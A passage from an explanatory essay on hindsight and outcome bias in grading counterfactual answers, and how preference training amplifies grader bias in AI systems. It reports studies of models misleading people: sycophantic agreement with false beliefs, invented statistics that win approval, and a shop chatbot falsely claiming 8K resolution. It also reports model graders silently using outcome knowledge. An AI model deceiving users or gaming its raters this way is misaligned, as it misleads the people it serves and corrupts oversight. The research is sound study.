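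Hiding the outcome is harder in court. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. Courts often separate liability from damages, but in 1995 there was no precedent for splitting a trial to hide the outcome. Jurors would probably guess the outcome anyway, since people seldom sue unless someone has been harmed.

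Hospital reviewers who only ever received files on patients who had died could guess that the next patient died too. To prevent this, a hospital could mix in files on patients who recovered and cut every file off at the decision under review. But if the person choosing what goes into the shortened file knows the patient died, they may still overemphasize the warning signs.

Training exercises offer more control. Motavalli and Nestel describe a simulated emergency in which a medical student and a nursing student treated a patient whose blood pressure was falling, and called for help only after his heart stopped. In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that they should have called earlier. But calling earlier would have meant losing one of only two people at the bedside, when nobody knew that the patient would get so much worse. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing such exercises for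 discussion before anything serious happens, or sometimes ending them before the patient deteriorates. They found no previous research on hindsight bias in medical simulations, and they did not test their suggestions.

### What a blinded grader loses

For a counterfactual question, hiding the outcome also hides evidence. In the hospital example from the beginning, a grader who doesn't know whether the man survived his operation should put his chance of surviving without it at 50%. This is how far that answer is from the correct one in each case:

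| What happened after surgery | Correct chance of surviving without surgery | Blinded answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient died | 30% | 50% | 20 points too high |
| The patient survived | 59% | 50% | 9 points too low |

Suppose that a grader who knows the outcome draws the correct conclusion from it but adds a bias of 10 points, about the size of the effect in Fischhoff's experiments. For a patient who died, the grader would say 20% or 40%, and either is closer to the truth than the blinded answer. For a patient who survived, the grader's error would be slightly larger than a blinded grader's. Blinding therefore helps only if the bias it prevents is larger than the error it causes. Nobody has measured the size of the bias for questions like this, and real graders may draw the wrong conclusion from the outcome.

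How much a grader loses by not knowing the outcome depends on how much it reveals about conditions that would have been the same under the supposed change. A man's death, for example, reveals a lot about his constitution, which he would have had with or without surgery. But the result of a bet on one fair roulette wheel reveals nothing about how a bet on another would have gone, so a blinded grader loses nothing.

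Hiding the outcome from reviewers can also change the question they answer. "Would he have lived without the operation?" reveals that the patient died, so reviewers must instead be asked how likely such a patient is to live without surgery, which is a forecast about a new patient. In a related criticism, *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider systematically when an outcome is useful evidence about earlier risks and decisions.

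### An estimate before the outcome and another after it

A two-stage procedure could keep the evidence and still make some of the bias visible. The grader first reads the case without the outcome and records a foresight estimate, then learns the outcome and gives a second estimate, explaining how far it has moved and why. In the hospital example, it would go like this:

| Stage | What the grader records | For the surgery patient |
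|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | How likely each hidden condition is | 50% strong, 50% weak |
| | How likely death after surgery is in each case | 10% if strong, 50% if weak, so 30% overall |
| | How likely survival without surgery is in each case | 80% if strong, 20% if weak, so 50% overall |
| After the outcome | What the death suggests about the patient | The chance that he was strong falls to 1/6 |
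| | The new answer to the counterfactual question | 1/6 × 80% + 5/6 × 20% = 30% |

The second estimate should drop from 50% to 30%. A grader who says 45% has moved only a quarter of the way, and one who says 70% has moved in the wrong direction. We couldn't detect either error from the final answer alone, because nobody knows whether this patient would have lived.

The separate figures for strong and weak patients need to be recorded, not just the overall 50%. Otherwise the grader could adjust the reasoning to suit the answer by deciding after the death that surgery had always been dangerous even for strong patients. Tetlock similarly asked experts beforehand how likely an event would be under their own theory and under a rival one.

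On the form, the grader should also re-estimate the risk of surgery as it looked beforehand. That estimate should stay at 30%, even though the answer to the counterfactual question changes. If it rises to 60% and the grader can't point to anything they overlooked in the original file, the rise is probably due to hindsight bias.

The grader's explanation needs to identify what would have been the same without the operation. If a post-mortem reveals a fatal infection, that is a reason to lower the estimate. A reaction to the anaesthetic is not, if strong patients are just as likely to have one. Writing only that the operation "went badly" gives no reason to change the estimate.

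Recording forecasts before an event is an established way to detect hindsight bias, as in the study of Nixon's trips, but it is less clear that doing so prevents the bias. Scientists often record forecasts when they preregister a study, which means publishing their predictions or planned analyses before they see the results. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that, in this survey, preregistration had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the researchers said their results were.

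This survey can't show what effect preregistration has, because researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister. Blank and colleagues also suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is, in which case there may have been little bias for preregistration to prevent. Even if a written forecast doesn't change how obvious a result feels, other people can still use it to check what the forecaster expected.

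The second stage has less support. Tetlock's experts usually changed their minds too little when their forecasts failed, and graders who have committed to a number may be just as stubborn. The explanation could also strengthen hindsight bias, as a good causal story tends to do. Asking for one reason to move the estimate and one reason to leave it alone might help, but this is an extrapolation from the experiments with diagnoses. No experiment seems to have tested whether the whole procedure improves answers to counterfactual questions.

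The first stage is also impossible when graders already know what happened, as they would with the Cuban missile crisis. It works best for obscure cases, and each grader can do it only once per case.

Simulated worlds would allow a proper test of whether committing to an early estimate reduces the bias. In the invented results for the Inca, the correct chance of winning without the river was 46% for someone who didn't know how the original game ended and 70% for someone who knew the Inca had won. Researchers could tell one group about the victory from the start and have another commit to an estimate before hearing about it. If the first group's final estimates averaged 85% and the second's averaged 75%, committing early would have removed two-thirds of the bias. If the second group's averaged 50%, committing early would have made people ignore most of the evidence the victory provided.

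## Training AI on human ratings of counterfactual answers

Preference training can turn a modest bias among graders into an answer that an AI system gives almost every time. Suppose people ask an AI system whether the man who died after surgery would have lived without the operation, and it gives two answers equally often. The accurate answer is that he probably would not have, because his chance of surviving without it was about 30%. The other answer is simply that he would have lived. Graders compare the two, and 60% choose "he would have lived". The 60% is invented, but the rest of the calculation uses the standard formulas of preference training.

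### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a grader will prefer one to the other. The odds here are 60 to 40, so:

*Reward gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405*

Only differences between scores matter, so we can give the accurate answer 0 and "he would have lived" 0.405.

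The developers then adjust the AI system to raise its average score, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty keeps the system from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It equals a number, β, multiplied by a standard measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, though they write β for the inverse of the number used here. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) For two answers, the solution is:

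*New odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)*

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 0.405 ÷ 0.1 = 4.05, and e to that power is about 58. The odds started even, so they become about 58 to 1, or 98% to 2%.

Training stops there because removing the last 2% of accurate answers would raise the average score by about 0.007 but increase the penalty by about 0.009.

This is how often the trained system would say "he would have lived", starting from even odds:

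| Graders who choose "he would have lived" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a β of 1, the system reproduces the graders' split, and with a smaller β it exaggerates the majority's preference. This helps when the majority is right. If only 40% of graders chose "he would have lived", training with a smaller β would nearly eliminate that answer. A bias is therefore most harmful when it moves the majority from the accurate answer to the wrong one.

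The result also depends on the starting model. If that model produced "he would have lived" only 1% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise the rate to 37%, not 98%.

These figures describe an ideal case with unlimited data and perfect training. Real training does not reach the ideal solution, and reward models apply patterns learned from some questions to others. A reward model might learn from cases like this one that graders favor answers that call a death avoidable, and then reward such answers in cases where graders would have rejected them.

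Hiring more graders doesn't remove a bias they share, just as with panels of hospital reviewers. As graders are added, the measured share settles at 60% and the reward gap at 0.405 instead of zero. Shapira and colleagues analyze the case of unlimited data, which has no sampling error, and still find the bias.

Taking a majority vote makes the bias worse. If three graders vote on each pair, "he would have lived" wins the majority on 64.8% of pairs, and a reward model trained only on the winning answers learns a reward gap of 0.61.

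Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the system write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Even a small difference in score then determines which answer is kept. If half of the system's answers are "he would have lived" and those all score slightly higher than the others, the system will give that answer 97% of the time when it chooses from five.

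Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the system's reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers made the system agree more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

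They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. This would be hard to do for counterfactual questions. Subtracting 0.405 from the score of "he would have lived" would restore even odds in the example, but 9 of the 30 patients who died would have lived. The penalty would also lower the scores of correct answers, which nobody can identify from the wording.

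### What each bias predicts

The calculation assumes a bias that researchers have not yet measured in people grading AI answers. Experiments on judgments of events and decisions suggest where to look for it.

If hindsight bias affects ratings of counterfactual answers, graders who know the outcome will favour answers that overstate how likely it was to happen anyway. In the invented results for the Inca, someone who knows that they won should put their chance of winning without the river at 70%. Researchers could have graders choose between 70% and 85% in some trials and between 70% and 55% in others. Both wrong answers are 15 points out, but graders with hindsight bias would choose 85% more often than 55%. To check whether people simply prefer higher numbers, a control group who don't know how the game ended could choose between their own correct answer, 46%, and answers 15 points above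 or below it.

In the surgery example, hindsight bias would favour "he would have died anyway", which happens to be closer to the truth. The imagined preference for "he would have lived" would have to come from something else strong enough to outweigh that bias.

Outcome bias is one possible source of error in ratings of counterfactual answers. It affects ratings of decisions, but a low opinion of a surgeon's decision to operate could also lead graders to rate the alternative highly. To test this, researchers need a case in which the result gives no evidence about the alternative. Suppose a gambler bets on one of two fair coins and someone asks whether he would have won with the other. The accurate answer is an even chance, whether he won or lost. If outcome bias affects the ratings, graders should choose "he would probably have won" more often if he lost than if he won.

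Researchers could test whether mutability affects grading by using the case of the man who came home too late to save his wife. On the timings given earlier, he would have been too late even if he had not stopped for a drink. Researchers could tell half of the graders that he stopped for a drink every evening and the other half that he had never done so before. If mutability affects grading, graders who think the stop was unusual will favor the answer "he would have been in time without the drink" more often, although it is equally false for both groups.

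Graders will probably prefer answers that fit their own theory, even when the evidence points the other way. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, developed a way to detect this in AI agents that would also work for people. They took biology questions with accompanying data and prepared versions in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. On 18 questions, agents built on Claude were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. They passed a stricter test only 41% of the time. It required them to answer the original question correctly, react when the evidence was missing and change their answer when it was reversed. On ten questions about genes, hiding the genes' names raised the share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, which suggests that they had been relying on prior beliefs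 about those genes.

A test of human graders could use data from an economy simulated with and without a tax cut. Half of the graders would see figures showing that the cut helped and half would see figures showing that it hurt, with the president's party either named or hidden. The prediction is that partisans will follow the figures less often when they know the party.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary preference data, because graders who share a user's mistake may choose the answer that repeats it. They expect the effect to be strongest when the same person asks the question and grades the answers, but they have not tested this. If they are right, a historian who asks an AI system about the origins of the First World War would be a poor grader of its reply.

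### What human feedback rewards

The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't. Sycophancy is easier to measure than bias about counterfactual questions because the user's belief usually appears in the conversation and researchers often know the right answer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about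 6 percentage points. But in the idealised calculation above, a 56% preference would become 92% with β at 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a common misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. People who judged the same explained corrections without internet access also mostly preferred them, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

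The systems in that study are now several generations old, and newer work gives a more mixed picture of the data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement that was appropriate from agreement that was not. They analysed three collections of human preferences, using a language model to label how far each answer agreed with the user:

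| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Sharma and colleagues used the HH-RLHF collection. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using a public website, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and it was often largest where the user was right. There were exceptions, such as invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where agreement had an advantage of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, agreement with such claims had a disadvantage of 2.3 points.

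Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the surgery example, so a preference of that size is realistic for some kinds of answer. But these percentages combine many questions, and the winning answers may have been better in other ways, so we can't use them in the formula to predict that training will make a system agree 98% of the time. The differences between collections also suggest that graders' instructions and backgrounds matter a great deal.

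### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer about a story and 10 minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41–47%, depending on the reward model, to 65–70%. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

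Some of the trained models' answers supported the wrong choice with invented statistics or selective quotations. The models' faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tried.

A later check casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they supplied the missing text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They still think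 that training on human feedback can encourage systems to mislead people.

The flawed experiment may be more relevant to counterfactual questions. Chandna and colleagues could fix the problem by restoring the missing pages, but nobody can supply a record of how the patient would have done without surgery. Graders do have some evidence, such as the survival figures for strong and weak patients, so they are better placed than a reward model with no story. But if they ignore those figures and choose whichever answer sounds right, the reward model will learn to do the same.

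Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model, again with the text cut short. Its accuracy stayed near chance, but training no longer made it less accurate. A reward based on poor information can therefore prevent a model from learning the truth without necessarily teaching it to deceive.

### Ratings after the consequences

One way to improve feedback is to let people see the results of an answer before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They simulated a shop where a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, must ask a chatbot about the products. In ordinary preference training, the customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation. This rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's hopes, and one model learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution.

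In RLHS, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rating comes after that. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false promise no longer pays. The ratings for training came from another language model, not from people, but Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
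|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning whether the product suited them | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The problem is easy to miss because people liked both chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought (first row).

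Hindsight helps graders in the shop example because the outcome directly tests what the chatbot said. If the chatbot promised 8K resolution and the television doesn't have it, the promise was false, and graders don't have to guess. The patient's death doesn't directly test "he would have lived without surgery", because he had the surgery. It is evidence of how ill he was. A careful grader can work out the 30% from it, but a less careful one may only feel that something else should have been done.

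In the shop study with people, only those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Those who bought nothing rated the chatbot again without knowing whether they had missed a good television.

Simulation can also make outcome bias fairly harmless when graders are judging advice. Suppose a system recommends one of two operations, with survival rates of 92% and 80%, and graders give an average rating of 0.85 if the patient lives and −0.05 if he dies, as Baron and Hershey's students did. If the simulation reproduces the true rates, the safer operation will average 0.78 and the riskier one 0.67. Individual ratings are still unfair, but the better advice gets the higher average. This averaging isn't possible for a counterfactual question about a particular patient who died, because every grader sees the same outcome.

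For these questions, it would be more useful to show graders a simulation of the alternative, but the quality of their feedback would then depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in their simulation give the chatbot no incentive to lie, since it can't influence those errors. A system trained to answer counterfactual questions would still learn to repeat the simulator's mistakes, because it would be rewarded for agreeing with the simulator.

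### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people chose between AI systems' answers to counterfactual questions and the researchers knew which answer was right. The closest work is *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which used *WhatIfBench*, a set of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The study collected answers from six AI models and had people score some of them. The raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between their overall scores.

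That is much better agreement than hospital reviewers achieve, but the task was different. Half the score depends on whether the answer states each causal step clearly, and the other half on whether it respects the question, covers the important mechanisms and admits uncertainty. Wang and colleagues chose these criteria because their questions have no single known answer. An answer could therefore score highly for a clear and sensible chain of events that would never have happened.

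Two other studies are closely related. In *Deriving Strategic Market Insights with Large Language Models* (2025), people judged 500 AI-written counterfactuals about financial headlines, but there was no agreed set of correct judgments to compare theirs with. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a planned study in which 400 people each judge a debate between AI systems. It covers the effects of anchoring on an early figure, jargon, overlooked fallacies and length on judges, but not hindsight or outcome bias.

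A direct test would need a world that researchers can rerun, like the simulations in the FOCUS forecasting programme. Graders would read about one run and then see two AI answers to a question about what would have happened if something in that run had been different. One answer would be accurate, and the other would be the one most people give when they have little information. Only half of the graders would know how the original run ended. The answers should be equally long and confident so that graders can't choose based on style.

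Scoring needs care because knowing the outcome can change which answer is correct, as it did for the Inca. The simplest solution is to use questions for which the same answer is better in both conditions. The answer scored as accurate should also be based on the available evidence, not on the result of a single rerun, which could be luck.

*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) provides 547 questions that could be used in research on human ratings of counterfactual answers. The questions are about simulated factories, computer systems, pharmacies and loan offices, and their exact answers come from reruns that keep the random events the same. One question asks when a job would have finished if a technician had been away all morning. If the technician never worked on that job or any before it, it would have finished at the same time. Graders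 who know that the job finished late may well prefer an answer that blames the absence or explains how to avoid the delay.

The same collection could supply realistic wrong answers. One AI-written program reproduced a loan office's records perfectly but assumed every applicant took a day to fill in a form. When asked what would have happened if someone had finished in one second, it gave a time that was a day late. So far, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues have used the questions to test software checks and AI judges, but not people.

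Graders could also record their own estimate before they see any AI answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar procedure for factual questions, in which people set a slider to show how sure they are, reveal the AI's answer and then set the slider again. Comparing the two settings would show whether a grader chose the intuitive answer because they already believed it or because the AI's answer persuaded them.

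### When intuition is right

Intuition often agrees with the truth, so rewarding it may do little harm. People were good at predicting where a ball would have gone, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preference for agreement arose where agreement was right. An experiment that used only questions whose intuitive answer is wrong would exaggerate the danger, so the test should also include questions whose intuitive answer is correct, paired with a less intuitive wrong answer.

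Even so, a bias on a minority of questions could matter. Suppose that intuition is right on 80% of questions, that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that β is 0.1. These are invented results:

| | Intuition right | Intuition wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders who choose the accurate answer, outcome hidden | 75% | 55% | 71% |
| Graders who choose the accurate answer, outcome shown | 85% | 40% | 76% |
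| Accurate answers from a system trained on the first group | almost 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Accurate answers from a system trained on the second group | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

The graders who know the outcome are right more often overall, but training on their ratings produces the worse system, so developers who checked only overall accuracy would choose the wrong group. Training makes the system almost always give the answer that a clear majority of graders prefer. These graders' extra accuracy on easy questions therefore barely improves the system, while the system repeats their mistakes on hard questions almost every time.

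This again assumes ideal training that treats each question separately. Researchers could check this assumption by training a small reward model on each group's choices and testing both models on new questions. The human part of the study would need only about 170 graders per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 55% to 40%, if each grader judged one pair in which intuition was wrong.

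### Whether explanations would correct the graders

Graders might also change their minds if the accurate answer came with a good explanation. Results from Claude 2's reward model are encouraging, since it nearly always scored agreement above a bare correction but usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement. "He probably would have died anyway" sounds evasive by itself. It is more convincing if the system adds that most patients who die after this operation are weak, and that weak patients seldom survive without it.

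An AI system can also explain a wrong answer. For example, the explanation "He was well enough to have the operation, and the operation killed him" is easy to follow and may be true, but it doesn't establish that he would have lived without the operation.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models' explanations of their own behaviour help others predict it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted how another model would answer a changed version of a question. On one set of questions, seeing the other model's explanation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45% to 59%. Most of the gain came from attempting more predictions; accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 73% to 77%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weaker models make such predictions but misled stronger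 ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

AI models made the predictions in all of these results, so human graders may respond differently. The proposed experiment could test this by giving some graders only the answers and others the same answers with a short explanation of each. If explanations help, the accurate answer should get a larger share of the votes in the second group, even when the wrong answer's explanation is just as well written.

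## Language models as graders

Developers can replace human graders with language models, which are cheap and can score thousands of answers a day. But outcome information can affect a model's grades too. The prompt may include the outcome, as Fischhoff's booklets included how the Gurkha war ended, or the model may have learned it in training. Deleting the sentence that reports a patient's death hides the outcome if the patient is obscure, but deleting the ending from a prompt about the Cuban missile crisis doesn't, because the model learned it in training.

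### When the prompt states the outcome

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Every test presents a management decision in two nearly identical versions, only one of which contains the feature meant to cause the bias. The model answers them in separate sessions. The usual score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 40% and 60% would score 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. A positive score means the answers differ in the direction of the human bias.

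The 20 models scored 0.33 on average for hindsight bias, ranging from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Random answers scored 0.01. These scores don't translate into percentage points, because answers of 10% and 20% would score 0.5 although they are closer together than 40% and 60%. The models are also long out of date.

Models have sometimes shown larger effects than people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2023) repeated human experiments with language models, including one on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models' hindsight effects were much larger than people's. Across the experiments, Almeida et al. found that models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because the models' answers varied less.

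Low variation in the answers can inflate an effect size even when the shift is no larger. If knowing the outcome adds 10 points, Cohen's d is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 20 points and 2 when it is 5.

In preference training, however, low variation can make the same bias more harmful. Suppose a grader rates "he would have lived" 5 points above the accurate answer on average, and the gap varies between judgments along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. About 60% of judgments will favour the wrong answer. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, about 84% will. A developer might prefer the second grader because it is more consistent, but its ratings would train the system more strongly towards the error.

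Newer models can overcorrect when told to set a known outcome aside. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the models that one outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave that outcome slightly lower probabilities, on average, than when they did not know it had happened. The drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and its settings.

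Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside. The instruction therefore affected the model more than a similar one had affected Fischhoff's students, but the model's estimates still differed from those it gave when it did not know the outcome. The situations come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and Jhang could not identify the cause of the overcorrection.

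Model graders can also give too much weight to the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses the term "fallacy oversight" for when a grader ignores a logical error because the conclusion is correct. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) shows how much such a grader could miss. Five AI systems worked through patients' cases with access to the complete record. They reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 77.8% of runs, but made a clinically unacceptable decision along the way in 88.7%. At least 66.5% of runs therefore had both an acceptable diagnosis and an unacceptable decision. The study's grader identified these decisions by judging each one on what was knowable at the time.

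A grader can also be misled when it has access to the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model had to check whether 200 rows of data had moved to a new database. It confirmed that all 200 had, but still gave the work a failing grade after reading a false warning attributed to an expert. Graders of counterfactual questions can't check the facts in this way.

### Lessons from a chance failure

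Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects a model's next decision through the notes it keeps. Some AI agents write lessons from completed tasks and read them before similar ones. If a good choice fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson against making it again.

The experiment used 256 imaginary settings, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools. A log showed that one tool had worked in 80–93% of its past runs and the other in 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned that run a success or a failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

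One failure should hardly matter. If a tool has worked 204 times out of 240, or 85%, another failure lowers its record to 84.6%. Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that the better tool would remain better after any single result. These are the averages for 11 models after the better tool had failed:

| Saved note | Share choosing the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson from a success with the better tool | 0.4% |
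| Lesson from the failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson from the failure, after an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| Lesson from the failure, after a neutral instruction that allowed "no change needed" | 3.1% |

The ordinary instruction for failures was to provide "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which presupposes that something needs fixing. The neutral instruction worked better on average, but it changed two things at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. Neither the neutral instruction nor the reminder about what was known worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate was 16.9% under the ordinary instruction, 18.4% with the reminder and 15.2% with the neutral instruction.

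Models also differed. With the ordinary lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of the switching was defensible. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in the half of the settings where failures were independent according to the log, and 18.1 points in the half where a failure might have been a sign of a continuing fault. The lesson contained no facts beyond the log and the reported result, but the new session was told only that its notes came from earlier runs, so it could have treated the lesson as evidence of wider experience.

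Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The experiment therefore found that models responded to unlucky failures, but not that they generally copied whatever had just worked. It measured their next choice, not whether they thought the other tool would have succeeded in the failed run.

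### When the model remembers what happened

Telling a model to disregard what it learned in training only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some about events from before their training data ended and some about later events. The models were more accurate about the earlier events, whose outcomes could have been in their training data. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this accuracy gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and world affairs, perhaps because the training data contained more about elections and wars.

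The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on events from the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about.

A grader's written reasoning may not reveal its knowledge of later events. Models trained to reason at length did not mention later events in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they showed a larger gap than the other models. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues also found that models often relied on later knowledge despite explicit cutoff dates.

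In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) examined what triggers this knowledge in 15 models from seven developers. The models received monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 to 2026 and wrote hypotheses about where the market would go. Each snapshot contained only figures that officials had published by that month. Jia compared the share of pessimistic hypotheses in 11 crisis months, including late 2008 and March 2020, with the share in 36 calm months.

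Suppose that, with the date hidden, 45% of a model's calls are pessimistic in crisis months and 35% in calm ones, a gap of 10 points. If showing the date changes these shares to 70% and 30%, the gap grows to 40 points, and the date effect is the 30-point increase. The economic data are the same in both versions, so the extra pessimism must come from what the model associates with the date.

Jia also put false dates on the data, shifting them by five and a half years. The false-date effect measures how much more the pessimism followed the false date than the true one. These are results for five of the models:

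| Model | Date effect, in points | False-date effect, in points | Years identified correctly from undated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% |

The last column covers months before the end of 2024. Jia found clear date effects in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 where the effect could be measured. The cause might be newer training text or a change in training methods. Llama 3.1 70B could recall past outcomes, but the date did not affect its calls, so a model that can recall outcomes does not always use them.

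Jia uses three further measures to test whether the date effect disappears for months after the model's knowledge ends, estimate when that knowledge ends, and test whether the link between recall and correct calls differs for optimistic and pessimistic signals. In the 12 models for which Jia could measure the cutoff, recall of outcomes stopped between December 2023 and October 2025, up to eight months before the developer's stated date. Someone who relies on the stated date may therefore misjudge which events a model knows about.

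The results also depend on how the model is run. Qwen3.6-27B had a date effect of 19.3 points with its internal numbers stored in 8 bits and 17.2 points with 4 bits. With 16 bits, the effect was only 5.6 points and not clearly different from zero. Kimi-K2.6 could not complete the date identification test because, for 256 of 258 months, it used up its whole text allowance on reasoning before answering. Developers therefore need to test a grader in the exact form they will use.

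Using knowledge of the period is an error in Jia's task, which asks for a judgment from the data available at the time. Such knowledge can be legitimate evidence for a counterfactual question. A model judging whether war would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo should use information about July 1914. The same information would bias its estimate of how likely war was, given only what was known that spring.

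### Consulting a copy that does not know

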